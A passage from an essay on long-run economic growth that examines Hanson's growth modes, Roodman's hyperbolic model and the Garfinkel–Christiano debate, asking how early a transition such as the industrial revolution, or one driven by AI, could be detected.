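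Farming fits the idea even better. According to Hanson, populations living on domesticated plants and animals grew exponentially for several thousand years before farming came to dominate. These people were separate from the foragers and lived largely on separate land, so in principle someone could have counted them.

The CES version, which Hanson prefers, is much less helpful here. In that fit, the industrial mode already has a tenth of the weight in 1806, but y is only one 14-billionth of x. No census could detect a sector that small, and y probably doesn't represent anything measurable. The idea of a small, fast-growing sector that could be found early therefore applies mainly to the plain sum.

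### How much notice a small sector gives

Suppose that an old sector grows at 3% a year and a new one at 30%, both compounding continuously. The ratio of new to old then grows at 27% a year, so

years needed = ln(final ratio / starting ratio) / 0.27

When the new sector has 1% of output, the ratio of its output to the rest of the economy's is 1 to 99. At 10% of output the ratio is 1 to 9, eleven times higher, and reaching it takes ln(11)/0.27, or 8.9 years. Growing from 1% to half of output, where the ratio is 1 to 1, takes ln(99)/0.27, or 17 years. Total growth is 3% plus 27% times the new sector's share.

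| New sector's share of output | Years since it had 1% | Growth of total output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | −17.1 | 3.003% |
| 0.1% | −8.6 | 3.03% |
| 1% | 0 | 3.27% |
| 5% | 6.1 | 4.35% |
| 10% | 8.9 | 5.7% |
| 25% | 12.9 | 9.75% |
| 50% | 17.0 | 16.5% |
| 90% | 25.2 | 27.3% |

When the new sector makes up 1% of the economy, it has raised total growth by about a quarter of a percentage point, well within normal variation. Someone who watches only total growth and becomes suspicious when it reaches 5% has about nine years before the sector makes up half the economy. Someone who has followed the right sector since it was 0.1% of the economy has almost 26 years. The extra notice is worth having if anyone can identify the sector early enough.

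The length of the warning depends on the gap between the growth rates. If the new sector grows at 10% a year instead of 30%, it takes 66 years to go from 1% to half of the economy. If it doubles every 2.3 weeks, it takes less than four months.

That last rate is one of Hanson's forecasts for the next mode, and it would make the new sector almost impossible to spot early. A sector growing that fast would go from one cent of annual output to half the world economy in a little over two years. So if the next mode grows as fast as Hanson thinks, it either doesn't exist yet or is about to dominate the world economy.

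His illustration of the next transition allows more time, because he assumes that the new mode complements the old one as strongly as industry complemented farming. He supposes that the change first becomes noticeable in 2041, when the growth rate is 6% above its previous level (3.18% instead of 3%, for example). In 2040 the rate is less than 0.4% above that level. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did between two million BCE and 2040.

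"Noticeable" overstates the change, because growth varies by far more than that from one year to the next. Nobody could tell in 2041 that anything had happened. Hanson's 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, measures time from when growth clearly departs from its usual fluctuations. If the change is as gradual as the industrial revolution was, the economy is doubling every year within three years of that point and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that.

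The same article gives a reason to doubt that the new sector would already be growing at its future speed before the transition. Hanson pictures all the tasks in the economy as a landscape and machines as a rising sea, with machines doing the tasks below the waterline and people doing the rest. The sea has risen slowly for centuries, and machines have mostly raised the value of the work left to humans. But if a great many jobs lie at about the same height, as they might for machines close to human ability, a small further rise would flood all of them. Growth would then speed up because people could build machine workers faster than they can raise human ones, and because computing costs fall faster than the economy grows. Before that rise, the machine sector could look quite ordinary.

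### Which sector?

Hanson says that fast-growing processes inside an economy nearly always lose speed once they get big, because the economy around them leaves them too little room to keep growing. Only in exceptional cases does one of them reshape the economy so thoroughly that total growth rises to match it. Fast-growing sectors are common, so an observer who finds one needs another reason to think it is the rare exception.

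A sector can grow quickly for a very long time without settling whether a transition is coming. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* examines six measures of progress in storing, transmitting and processing information, five of them going back to the nineteenth century. All six improved faster than exponentially. They measure performance rather than the value of output. Still, anyone who followed them would have seen a steadily strengthening signal for a hundred years, while American output per head kept growing at 2% a year.

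Fast growth in even a large part of the world economy can be a misleading sign of a coming transition. Davidson notes that China's economy grew by an average of 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018, about three times the world rate. China was catching up with technology that already existed elsewhere, and its growth slowed as it got closer.

On Hanson's account, an observer in 1750 should have watched journals. But Hanson chose journals in the twentieth century, when he already knew what growth rate he was looking for. The possible measures also grew at different rates. "Important" discoveries doubled every 20 years, journals every 15 and American engineers every 10. Hanson suggests that the basic unit of growth is close to published papers if the industrial doubling time is 15 years, and to a broader measure of scientific activity if it is 6. With so many measures to choose from, one was likely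 to match the rate he was looking for.

The number of journals doubled only every 30 years between 1650 and 1750, so its growth sped up later. Scientific publishing is still a tiny part of world output, so the two-sector arithmetic can apply only to whatever larger activity journals reflect, not to journals themselves. An observer in 1750 would have had to guess what that activity was, and could have made a reasonable case for coal, colonial trade or sugar instead.

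In 1400 there was probably no fast-growing sector to find. If the growth mode that doubles every 15 years made up 0.3% of world output in 1750, extrapolating backward puts its worldwide output in 1400 at about $140 a year in 1990 dollars, roughly a third of what Maddison thought one person needed to survive. Printing began in Europe half a century later and would have looked like an obvious candidate for such a sector, since presses there had produced millions of books within about fifty years. But on Roodman's figures, world output grew more slowly in the two centuries after 1500 than in the century before. Printing may well have been necessary for the journals, and so for everything that followed them, but it would have given a warning about three hundred years too early.

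Economic reasoning may identify the right sector where growth rates can't. Hanson's 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum argues that no innovation that improves only one small sector can raise total growth very far, because each further improvement to one part adds less to the whole. That rules out energy, transport, communications, mining and construction, each a small percentage of a rich economy. It also rules out radical nanotechnology, which he expected would only make capital cheaper for manufacturing, less than 10% of American output. Human labour remains a candidate because wages directly account for about two-thirds of income in rich countries. On this view, we should watch for a technology that can replace or greatly improve workers in general.

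The criterion is sensible, and it would have picked out farming, because food was most of what a hunting economy produced. It would have worked less well in 1750, when most people worked on the land and the supply of land was limited. An observer looking for the economy's biggest constraint might therefore have chosen better ploughs or new colonies, and few would have chosen a handful of learned periodicals.

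### The missing sector of 2021

If world growth were about to reach 30% a year, some sector with room to become most of the economy should already be growing at about that rate. Manufacturing, for example, outgrew the rest of the economy before the industrial revolution noticeably affected output. In 2021, no sector was growing at anywhere near 30%, and Davidson found this partly convincing as an objection to forecasts of explosive growth. He agreed that signs should appear before explosive growth shows up in any country's national accounts, and because there were none, he was somewhat sceptical that it would arrive within two decades.

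Beyond that, he thought little could be concluded from the objection, because nobody knew how long in advance the signs should appear or what they would look like. One open question he listed was what could be learned from Britain's economy before its industrial revolution. That is the historical case most worth studying before relying on this kind of warning.

Davidson also thought that a sign might already be visible in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. He cited a forecast that the market for deep learning, its most successful technique, would grow by 42% a year between 2017 and 2023. A market that began with 0.01% of world output and kept up that pace would reach 1% in about 14 years and half in about 29. But Davidson pointed out that many small sectors grow fast for a while and never affect the total. What set machine learning apart, in his view, was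 that it might eventually automate a large share of mental work. That is much the same criterion as Hanson's, and here too the theory does the selecting. The growth rate only makes the candidate worth a look. (Revenue from AI has grown much faster than 30% a year since 2021, so the objection now has to be that the sector is still small and may slow down.)

### Forecasts from two transitions

Hanson made one check of his method that doesn't rely on hindsight about sectors. He refitted both models using only data up to 1900 and asked how much output would grow by 2000. The sum of four exponentials gave a factor of 35, close to the actual 37 in his data. His preferred CES model gave only 22, mainly because it put the start of industrial dominance at about 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of the final doubling time barely changed, from 6.4 years to 6.3. He concluded that these models estimate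 growth rates better than dates, which limits their use as a warning.

The factors of 35 and 37 are impressively close, though DeLong's allowance for new goods accounts for part of the rise. The larger problem is that the industrial revolution was well under way by 1900, so the check shows only that someone could have projected a transition already in progress. A forecaster using data up to 1700 would have had almost no sign of industry to fit.

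To forecast how fast the economy will grow in the next mode, Hanson assumes that the speedup over industry will be about as large as the speedups in earlier transitions. The economy doubled 246 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and it doubles 144 times as fast under industry as under farming. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by 144 gives a new doubling time of a little over two weeks, and dividing by 246 gives nine days. To estimate when the next mode will arrive, he assumes that each mode enlarges the economy by a similar factor before the next one begins.

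Hanson's results changed a good deal from one version to the next. He announced the first to a mailing list in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), and a much more dramatic one in a message of April 2000. By December 2000, his estimate of the next doubling time had fallen to days, although he now wrote that history only "weakly suggests" it.

| Version | When the next mode might arrive | Its doubling time |
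|---|---|---|
| June 1998 | Within about 50 years | One month to four years |
| April 2000 | Within a century | Weeks |
| May 2000, sum of exponentials | 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162 | 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years |
| May 2000, CES | 1976, 1996 or 2072 | 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks |
| December 2000 | Within a century | Days |
| 2008 | Already overdue, or around 2075 | A week to a month |

Several of the dates had passed before Hanson published them. By 2008 the industrial economy had doubled ten times, compared with nine doublings for hunting and seven for farming, so if modes end after a similar number of doublings, this one should already have ended. The later dates, 2072, 2075 and 2162, come from comparing industry with the growth of animal brains over 550 million years, which isn't economic growth. In the May 2000 version, Hanson also tried counting only the doublings of each mode while it dominates,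 which moved the CES dates to 2067, 2075 and 2120. Hanson (1998) used a different model in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* and put the switch to fast growth about a century and a half away.

The doubling times agree much better, and Hanson called the estimate remarkably precise. But the agreement is between only two economic transitions (plus, again, the brains), and the figure for the industrial one depends on a 6.3-year doubling time that the world has never reached. If the speed-up factors are random draws from a lognormal distribution, a common assumption for ratios, the standard 95% prediction interval for the next factor, based on only 246 and 144, runs from about 0.5 to 68,000. The next mode's doubling time could then be anything from less than an hour to twelve years, which is slower than the industrial mode it replaces.

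Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is more sympathetic. In *A note on historical economic growth*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he grants that there is no very strong reason to expect growth modes to follow any pattern in their timing or speed, but he still finds Hanson's extrapolation reasonable as a best guess.

Hanson has also looked for tests in the distant past. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that growth should have accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 years ago to the farming world of 5,000 years ago, much as it did between 1600 and 1900. He cites a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan that was full of objects typical of much later sites. If farming villages did begin that early, that supports the idea that new modes start small, but it is harder to reconcile with his own May 2000 fit, in which farming replaced hunting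 abruptly. The post repeats his forecast of a new mode "within a century or so". One reader objected that this was a weak prediction because most people who heard it would die before it could be checked.

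## Whether history shows steady acceleration or a few jumps

Hanson's growth modes and the hyperbola of 1960 describe much the same history, but they imply different things to watch for. If output accelerates smoothly along a hyperbola, the growth rate shows how much time is left. With a scale effect of 0.55, growth of 3% a year means about 61 years to the singular date, and 6% means about 30. If growth instead stays level for centuries and then jumps, today's rate identifies the current era but gives little indication of when it will end. A less familiar possibility is additive growth, in which productivity rises by a similar amount each year instead of a similar percentage. The percentage rate then normally drifts downwards, so a rise means that something has already changed.

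### A hyperbola with random shocks

Roodman built the most careful version of smooth acceleration. He finished the paper in June 2020 and posted it to the preprint server arXiv in May 2026, and its data end in 2019. In simplified form, his equation is

growth rate = s·Y^B + δ + random shock

The first term is the hyperbolic formula again, with Y for gross world product. The constant δ lets output decline when what decays isn't replaced, and in the preferred fit it is close to zero. A new shock arrives at every instant. Since growth depends on the level of output, the effects of a shock last. For example, a plague that cuts output also slows later growth, while a lucky early invention speeds it up. When Roodman ran twenty simulated histories from 10,000 BCE, output reached infinity by 3000 BCE in one, but had not done so by 5000 CE in others.

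To fit the model, Roodman calculates how likely each observation was, given the one before, and chooses the values of s, B, δ and the size of the shocks that make the whole series most likely. This method can handle gaps of different lengths between observations because the range of likely outcomes widens with the gap. Kremer's older method attached a separate error to each interval and ignored how early shocks affect later growth. When Roodman tried both methods on simulated histories with a known B, the estimates of B from Kremer's method were spread nearly three times as widely.

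On the data Roodman prefers, B is 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05, and the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, give or take 16 years. The probability that this never happens is about 1 in 10^69. He doesn't believe that output will become infinite, and the date moves with the choice of data:

| Data | B | Median explosion year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE–2019, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
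| 10,000 BCE–2019, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| 1 million BCE–2019, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| 1 million BCE–2019, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| 10,000 BCE–2000, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| 10,000 BCE–2000, DeLong's output figures | 0.52 | 2022 |

Using yearly instead of ten-yearly figures after 1950 postpones the predicted date of infinite output by 26 years. Roodman prefers the ten-yearly figures because output tends to return to trend after a boom or slump, which could bias the estimate of B downwards. The 2031 date is more informative, because nineteen more years of data delayed it by sixteen years, to 2047. A predicted date that recedes almost as fast as time passes is a sign of exponential growth.

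### What the model missed

Roodman also tested the model against the past by refitting it for each date to earlier data only, simulating thousands of futures, and checking where actual output fell among them. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the forecasts from data up to 1700. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though by then the fit included some of the industrial revolution. The four figures since 1990 were all low, though the technical paper dates the low run from 1960. If the model were right, the percentiles would be scattered at random. A run of high values followed by low ones suggests that growth departed from its earlier pattern in the nineteenth century and has since been slower and steadier than the model implies.

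The growth rates show this more directly. The middle column below comes from putting Roodman's preferred values into the equation, without the shocks, at the start and end of each period.

| Period | Growth per year in the equation | Actual growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.016% to 0.018% | 0.005% |
| 1–1000 | 0.16% to 0.20% | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.20% to 0.32% | 0.17% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.32% to 0.40% | 0.19% |
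| 1700–1820 | 0.40% to 0.56% | 0.52% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.56% to 0.71% | 0.84% |
| 1870–1913 | 0.7% to 1.2% | 2.1% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.2% to 1.7% | 1.8% |
| 1950–1970 | 1.7% to 2.8% | 4.9% |
| 1970–1990 | 2.8% to 4.1% | 3.5% |
| 1990–2010 | 4.1% to 6.0% | 3.5% |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0% to 7.1% | 3.6% |

For a world economy of 2019's size, the equation gives growth of about 7% a year, but actual growth that year was 2.9%. The median date of 2047 depends on the 7% figure, which leaves about 25 years. With the same B, the actual growth rate leaves about 62 years, which puts the date in the early 2080s. The growth rate can only show how much time is left if the economy is on the curve, and the world economy has been below it for some time. Without shocks, output on the curve would grow by 80% between 2019 and 2026, while the actual increase has been roughly 20%.

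The model can accommodate a miss of that size because its random shocks are so large. At today's level of output, they have a standard deviation of about ten percentage points of growth a year, although yearly growth in Roodman's data has stayed between about −1% and 7% since 1950. Roodman warns that his equation may misjudge the randomness in history because it ties the size of the shocks rigidly to the scale effect. The model would also be an odd basis for a warning, because a rise in world growth from 3% to 5% would astonish most economists but only bring the economy closer to the growth rate that Roodman's curve predicts.

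### Instability

Roodman concludes more generally from the infinities that the human economy is unstable. Textbook growth models settle into steady growth because economists assume that something outside the model, such as population or technology, grows at a constant rate. When Roodman made every input depend on output, steady growth almost never occurred.

One of his simulations shows how sensitive such an economy can be to its starting values. It has technology, capital, population and skills, each of which helps the others grow. When population starts at 1 and the other three at 0.03117, output nearly stagnates for a very long time, then explodes around the year 1800. If the three start at 0.03107 instead, a third of one percent lower, decay outpaces growth and the economy never escapes poverty. In another version, production uses up natural resources. Output begins to explode, but then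 resources collapse and output falls to zero.

On this view, long acceleration warns of a large change but doesn't reveal its direction, much as Johansen and Sornette suggested. That may be right, but the warning is weak because it would have applied at almost any time in the past ten thousand years. The model's estimate of the probability of a takeoff also depends on where the data start. When fitted to data from a million years ago onward, the model estimates a 98% chance that our ancestors would never have taken off, with a wide margin of error. When fitted to data from 10,000 BCE onward, it makes takeoff practically certain. Roodman suggests that we may live in one of the lucky histories, since nobody would be writing papers in the others, or that the model is leaving out a great deal, "which surely it is."

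### How much of the record is guesswork

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) as a hobby project. He accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution but doubts that this continued an older trend. He first questions the data. As far as he can tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

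Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose atlas supplies most of the early population estimates, were fairly open about guessing some of them. They wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Different authors' totals seldom differ by more than 30%, but Roodman points out that they have copied and adjusted each other's work, so their agreement is weak evidence that the totals are accurate. He also found what looks like a large error in a 1984 article. It estimated that half a million humans lived between 500,000 and a million years ago, a figure Hanson had used, but the land area and population density in the same article multiply to 9.65 million.

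The income figures are also a problem. Historians think average income in Europe rose after the Black Death because fewer people shared the same land. But in Roodman's series, world income per head falls slightly between 1300 and 1400, because his interpolation ties income to population.

Whether growth appears to have accelerated before 1500 can depend on one uncertain population estimate. Roodman's series has 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 168 million in 1 CE and 438 million in 1500. That gives average growth of 0.037% a year before 1 CE and 0.064% afterwards, a clear acceleration. But if the true population in 1 CE was 50% larger, at 252 million, growth was 0.041% a year before that date and 0.037% afterwards, which is a slight slowdown. That larger figure is within the uncertainty range of plus or minus 75% that Roodman uses for 1 CE.

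Roodman tested whether such errors would change his forecast. He lowered all the output figures, by a lot for ancient dates and hardly at all for recent ones, then raised them in the same way. The median date moved only to 2050 and 2043, respectively. This is reassuring, though the test assumes that all the errors are in the same direction. It also suggests that the ancient figures have little influence on the result, which is close to Garfinkel's complaint.

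### A fit that depends on the modern rise

Garfinkel left out the modern figures and fitted population growth to a power of population, as Kremer had, using data from 10,000 BCE to 1700. The estimated power, which corresponds to B, had a confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to 0.5, so the data were consistent with constant exponential growth (B = 0). When he added later data one point at a time, the power wasn't clearly above zero until about 1750.

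The result depends somewhat on the method. If longer intervals get more weight, which is reasonable, the power is clearly above zero for most of the record. But this comes mostly from the slow growth between 10,000 and 5000 BCE. Without that interval, there is again no evidence of acceleration until about the industrial revolution.

Garfinkel's other point matters more for using acceleration as a warning. If the world had no growth before 1700 and a steady 2% a year from then on, its history would contain one jump, with no acceleration before or after it. Fitting the hyperbolic formula to this history would still give an estimate of B clearly above zero, because growth was faster when output was larger. A positive B in data that include the industrial revolution therefore can't show that growth was accelerating beforehand. Roodman's formal test does reject exponential growth, but only at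 a single constant rate for the whole of history, which hardly anyone believes in.

### The exchange with Roodman and Christiano

In his reply to *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested Kremer's value, B = 1, when any B above zero is enough for growth to accelerate to infinity. Garfinkel agreed that whether B exceeds zero is the more important question, and said he had only partly revised his document to focus on it.

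The correction weakens his case but doesn't reverse it. His interval for the years before 1700 contains zero, and its upper end is just below Roodman's 0.55. With data this poor, we can barely distinguish constant growth from hyperbolic growth that would reach infinity within decades.

Roodman complained that hardly anyone measures quality of fit, and he included Garfinkel in that criticism. Any curve fits any history if an error term can absorb the difference. To compare two curves, one has to specify what the errors should look like and then check, for example, whether they come in runs. The complaint is fair to make about Garfinkel's regressions, but Roodman reported that the errors in his own fit do come in runs. He told Garfinkel that he found it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and that he put significant weight on all the episodes being over.

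Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defended smooth acceleration at greater length. He accepted that the figures for 1 to 1500 are too noisy to support much, but noted that excluding them also removes some of the best evidence against a smooth curve, since growth in those centuries was slower than the curve implies. Without those figures, he would favor the simpler model. One noisy hyperbola has far fewer adjustable numbers than three separate exponentials, and growth clearly sped up after 1500, when the data are better.

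Part of the dispute is about how to count time. Garfinkel's regressions count each century equally. Christiano expects the wait for the next acceleration to be a small multiple of the current doubling time, so he counts doublings instead. By Roodman's figures, output doubled about seven times between 10,000 BCE and 1500 and about eight times between 1500 and 2019. If time is counted in doublings, the last five centuries carry slightly more weight than the eleven thousand years before them, and a few flat millennia are only weak evidence against the smooth curve. Counting this way also makes the slowdown since 1970 stronger evidence against the curve, because the economy has doubled more than twice since then.

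Garfinkel leans towards jumps partly because foraging, farming and industrial economies work so differently. Foragers can't accumulate much capital. Farming societies got nearly all their energy from plants, by eating them, feeding them to animals or burning them, and this put a soft ceiling on what each person could produce until fossil fuels removed it. He also notes that the industrial revolution began in Britain, while China had something like thirty times as many people and little technological progress. This is surprising if larger populations lead to more invention. In a modern comparison, bad institutions alone seem to have made growth many times slower in North Korea than in South Korea.

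Christiano replied that a long list of differences between farming and industrial societies is no argument for a jump. If seven things each affect growth and change at different times, their combined effect changes smoothly. Garfinkel answered with the economic historian Robert Allen's account, in which one change leads to the next. Expanding trade raised English wages, high wages and cheap coal made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and the machines then made growth self-sustaining. Christiano said that in this case he would mostly want to forecast the earlier boom. The boom in trade might even have served as a warning, but only to someone who already knew Allen's theory.

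By the end, the participants disagreed more about the past than about the future. Roodman observed that past jumps don't make another acceleration less likely, since Hanson's jumps lead to an even more dramatic forecast. Garfinkel thought two jumps in human history would support better than even odds of at least one more, although they wouldn't show when it would come. Christiano summed up his reading of long-run growth as "maybe, maybe not", and said it mostly made him look at what was happening in technology.

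### Counting people from what they left behind

Archaeology offers a check that doesn't rely on old guesses about world population. More people leave behind more charcoal, bones and other remains that can be dated by their radioactive carbon. Archaeologists count the dated remains from each period and correct for the fact that older material is more likely to have decayed or washed away. This gives a rough curve of relative population.

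Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, used this method to estimate long-run population growth over most of the period since the last ice age. They found growth of about 0.04% a year, with similar rates for societies taking up farming and foragers living at the same time. Roodman's series shows growth of only 0.005% a year between 10,000 and 5000 BCE, followed by much faster growth. Yet the two roughly agree on total growth. At 0.04% a year, a population grows 55-fold in ten thousand years, and in Roodman's series it grows 42-fold by 1 CE. The acceleration in the ancient part of the record may therefore come from how someone filled in the population figures between the start and end dates.

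A constant growth rate before recorded history counts against a smooth hyperbola. But if farming and foraging populations grew equally fast, the growth rate did not jump with farming either, which would leave the industrial revolution as the only clear transition.

Regional studies show less steady growth. In many of the graphs Garfinkel collected, population shoots up within a few centuries or so and then levels off or declines. The researchers often attribute the surge to the start of intensive farming. An average over thousands of years would hide surges like these, so they don't necessarily contradict the steady 0.04%. Roodman called this regional evidence his favourite part of Garfinkel's document, because it suggests that farming, like industry, brought distinct accelerations to different regions.

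Christiano was unconvinced, because when people change how they live, they also change what they leave behind. A village of farmers may produce more datable rubbish per person than a band of hunters. He also fitted curves to simulated random growth and got similar bumps, which would be easy to explain with a story. Neither Christiano nor Garfinkel was sure whether "intensive farming" had its own definition or just meant whatever farming was going on when the population began growing quickly. Garfinkel thought there was about a one in three chance that radiocarbon data are useless for this question.

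### Growth by addition

The economist Thomas Philippon, in *Additive Growth* (2022), and in later work with co-authors up to February 2026, questions an assumption that the other pictures share. Economists usually suppose that productivity, meaning the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, grows by a percentage. He argues that it grows by a roughly constant amount. New ideas add to what we can already do instead of multiplying it:

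exponential growth: dA/dt = g·A

additive growth: dA/dt = b

Suppose productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year. Its growth rate is 2% at first and falls to 1% by year 50, when productivity reaches 200. The rate falls only because the same gain is a smaller share of a bigger total. If the yearly gain then doubles to 4 points, the growth rate returns to 2% and starts to fall again.

Philippon and his co-authors find such changes in the size of the yearly gain near 1650, 1830 and 1930. In their account, productivity follows a straight line between these structural breaks. In the example, percentage growth declines for fifty years and then returns to 2%, which looks like a recovery even though the yearly gain has just doubled. Under this model, the yearly gain is therefore the better measure to watch.

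Anton Howes, an economic historian who joined the discussion of Garfinkel's document, gave a similar account of how technology spreads. The farms that benefit most from tractors buy them first, later buyers gain less, and eventually every farm has one. Each invention's contribution is therefore finite. When these contributions follow each other quickly, the total can look exponential, and when they are further apart, the economy seems to stagnate.

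An additive growth model fits long records poorly unless it includes the breaks. American income per head grew at about 1.7% a year from 1820 to 2016, a 27-fold rise. If it had risen by the same amount each year, its percentage growth rate would have fallen to a twenty-seventh of its starting value. Income also depends on capital, so this isn't a direct test of productivity, but the yearly gains clearly had to keep getting larger somewhere. A few straight lines, each steeper than the last, can approximate almost any rising curve, including a hyperbola. The model is most useful for forecasting between breaks, and it can't predict the next one.

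### What an observer would see beforehand

| Picture of history | Growth before a transition | Meaning of a rise in growth | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth acceleration with shocks | Rises with output, with long interruptions | Normal, or a return to the curve | A small multiple of the doubling time, with a wide margin |
| Steady eras separated by jumps | Roughly level | The jump has started, or the rise is temporary | Unknown until the jump is under way |
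| Surges and declines under a ceiling | Irregular, with no lasting trend | Usually a surge that will fade | Unknown, even if growth passes the old ceiling |
| Additive growth with breaks | The percentage rate drifts down | The yearly gain has already increased | Unknown |

Garfinkel thinks the most likely alternative to a hyperbola is that each era had a ceiling on its growth rate. Growth was irregular within an era but stayed below the ceiling until the ceiling changed. If so, a rate higher than any earlier in the era would be a much better sign of a coming transition than a rate that was merely rising, provided we knew the earlier rates.

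Even smooth acceleration gives little help in predicting the date of a distant transition. Christiano guessed, without checking, that someone using Roodman's model in the year 1000 would have been uncertain about the date of the industrial revolution by 500 to 1,000 years. He added that the true uncertainty would be greater, because the model treats each shock as independent, but one stagnant period tends to follow another.

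In the centuries just before industrialization, it would have been hard to choose between these pictures. Europe's population grew by roughly 50% between 1500 and 1700, but McEvedy and Jones estimate that China's doubled between 1000 and 1200, under the Song dynasty, and no industrial revolution followed. China's population more than doubled again in the eighteenth century, one of the fastest rises in its history, so an observer in 1800 who was looking for the next transition in population figures would have had good reason to watch China. Historians credit much of this growth to maize and potatoes from the Americas, which grew on land unsuited to rice or wheat. By one set of estimates, Chinese industry shrank by half between 1600 and 1840, and income per head fell by about a quarter. Christiano at first took the population surge as a sign that China was close behind Europe, but later agreed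 that it was probably a blip.

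## How early a change in growth can be detected

A surge in growth that soon faded would have misled anyone watching China in 1800. Someone watching Britain had a better chance of being right, because growth there continued. Britain also has unusually good economic records for those centuries. Its industrial revolution is therefore the best available test of how early an observer could have noticed a transition.

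Ege Erdil, a forecaster who later worked at the research group Epoch AI, argues from past transitions that, as a rule of thumb, people can see one coming only when it is less than half a doubling time away. The world economy now doubles about every 20 years, so we should expect no sign of the next transition until it is less than ten years away. He concludes that the lack of any sign today shouldn't change our estimate of the odds of a transition this century.

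The rule rests on two cases, farming and industry, and nobody kept accounts during the transition to farming. It has some logic, because a much faster sector takes over an economy before the old sector doubles. In the earlier example, a new sector grows at 30% a year inside an economy growing at 3%. Once total growth reaches 4%, the new sector needs about 12 years to make up half the economy, which is about half the old doubling time. If the new sector grows at 10% instead, the same change takes about 26 years, more than a whole doubling time. So Erdil's estimate fits a very fast transition but is too pessimistic for a slower one.

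Britain may not fit the pattern. A critic of Erdil's argument pointed to estimates in which British output grew by about 0.6% a year from 1476 to 1781, then by about 2% until the early 1900s. At 0.6% an economy doubles in a little over a century, while other farming societies took more than a thousand years to double their output. Either this faster growth was a warning that began three hundred years before the transition, or the transition had already begun by 1476.

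Erdil replied that the transition definitely hadn't happened by 1476. He thought it began in the first half of the seventeenth century and ended around the close of the Napoleonic Wars. He had relied partly on a clear break in British income per head in the mid-seventeenth century. But the break didn't show up in total output, and he accepted that the English Civil War might have caused it. He came to think the picture was less clear than he had supposed.

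### An observer in 1700

Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, claimed in an essay that decisive events may come before growth speeds up, and he had a similar argument with a commenter on it. Kokotajlo thought an observer of the world economy might first have said in 1700 that a faster era was perhaps beginning. The commenter thought growth was already extraordinary well before then.

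Kokotajlo used a published series of world output. The last column below, calculated from the same series, compares output at the end of each period with the highest earlier figure.

| Period | World growth per year | Output at the end, compared with earlier peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1000–1100 | 0.11% | 12% above |
| 1100–1300 | −0.11% | 19% below |
| 1300–1350 | 0.47% | 2% above |
| 1350–1400 | 0.21% | 11% above |
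| 1400–1500 | 0.27% | 31% above |
| 1500–1600 | 0.27% | 31% above |
| 1600–1650 | 0.12% | 6% above |
| 1650–1700 | 0.40% | 22% above |

The growth rate was lower in the half-century to 1700 than in the half-century to 1350. Kokotajlo set the earlier period aside as a recovery from disasters, and the last column supports this, because output ended the period barely higher than it had been in 1100. The figure for 1350 is also odd, since the Black Death was then killing a large part of Europe's population. By 1700, output was well above any earlier level. Comparing output with its previous peak is a simple way to tell new growth from recovery, and an observer with the right figures could have done it at the time.

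The 0.40% figure is fragile too, because it covers only fifty years, which followed fifty slow ones. Over the whole seventeenth century, growth in this series averaged 0.26%, no faster than in either of the two centuries before. Someone who measured growth once a century would have seen no acceleration in 1700. But it was unusual for growth to have kept up this pace for three hundred years, since it had averaged only 0.06% over the four centuries before 1400.

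The commenter's argument concerned this kind of persistence. In data from the Maddison Project, the population of the United Kingdom grew from 2 million in 1000 to 3.9 million in 1500, or about 0.14% a year. Growth then rose to 0.39% a year up to 1700 and 0.76% up to 1820. If the world had grown by 0.14% a year from 5000 BCE to 1000 CE, it would have expanded about four-thousandfold, while rough estimates of the actual increase are nearer fiftyfold. Kokotajlo objected that world output had grown faster than 0.14% in several earlier periods. The commenter agreed that growth can be quick for a while when people have plenty of land and food, but was surprised that it stayed so high for five centuries. Those centuries included the Black Death, which should have lowered the average.

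Population growth in Spain was less dramatic, at 0.11% a year until 1500 and 0.13% a year from 1500 to 1700. An observer in 1700 would therefore have needed to pick the right country, and Spain had long looked more promising because of its silver and empire.

The baseline for all these comparisons is shaky. According to Asterisk's *GDP*, every Maddison Project estimate for 1 CE comes from a single paper on the Roman economy. That paper had only one wheat price for a full century of Roman Egypt.

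Kokotajlo and the commenter ended closer to agreement than they began. In the commenter's modern version of the case, American output doubles in 15 years, then doubles again in 7, and a cautious observer admits only at the end of the second doubling that a faster era may have started. Kokotajlo thought that was about right. He suggested that respectable economists could still attribute the faster growth to catch-up and noise until about the fifth year of the second doubling. By then the economy would be growing by roughly 10% a year.

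### What people at the time expected

In 1696, Gregory King, an English herald and statistician, accurately estimated that England and Wales had about 5.5 million people. He expected the population to double in about six hundred years, reaching 11 million by 2300, but it reached that size in roughly 120 years.

Eighty years later, Adam Smith still reported in *The Wealth of Nations* that Britain's population was thought to need at least five hundred years to double, when it was about to double in around sixty. Smith was optimistic about trade and the division of labour, but he thought each country could acquire only as much wealth as its soil, climate, situation and laws allowed. After that it would stop growing, as he believed China had long ago.

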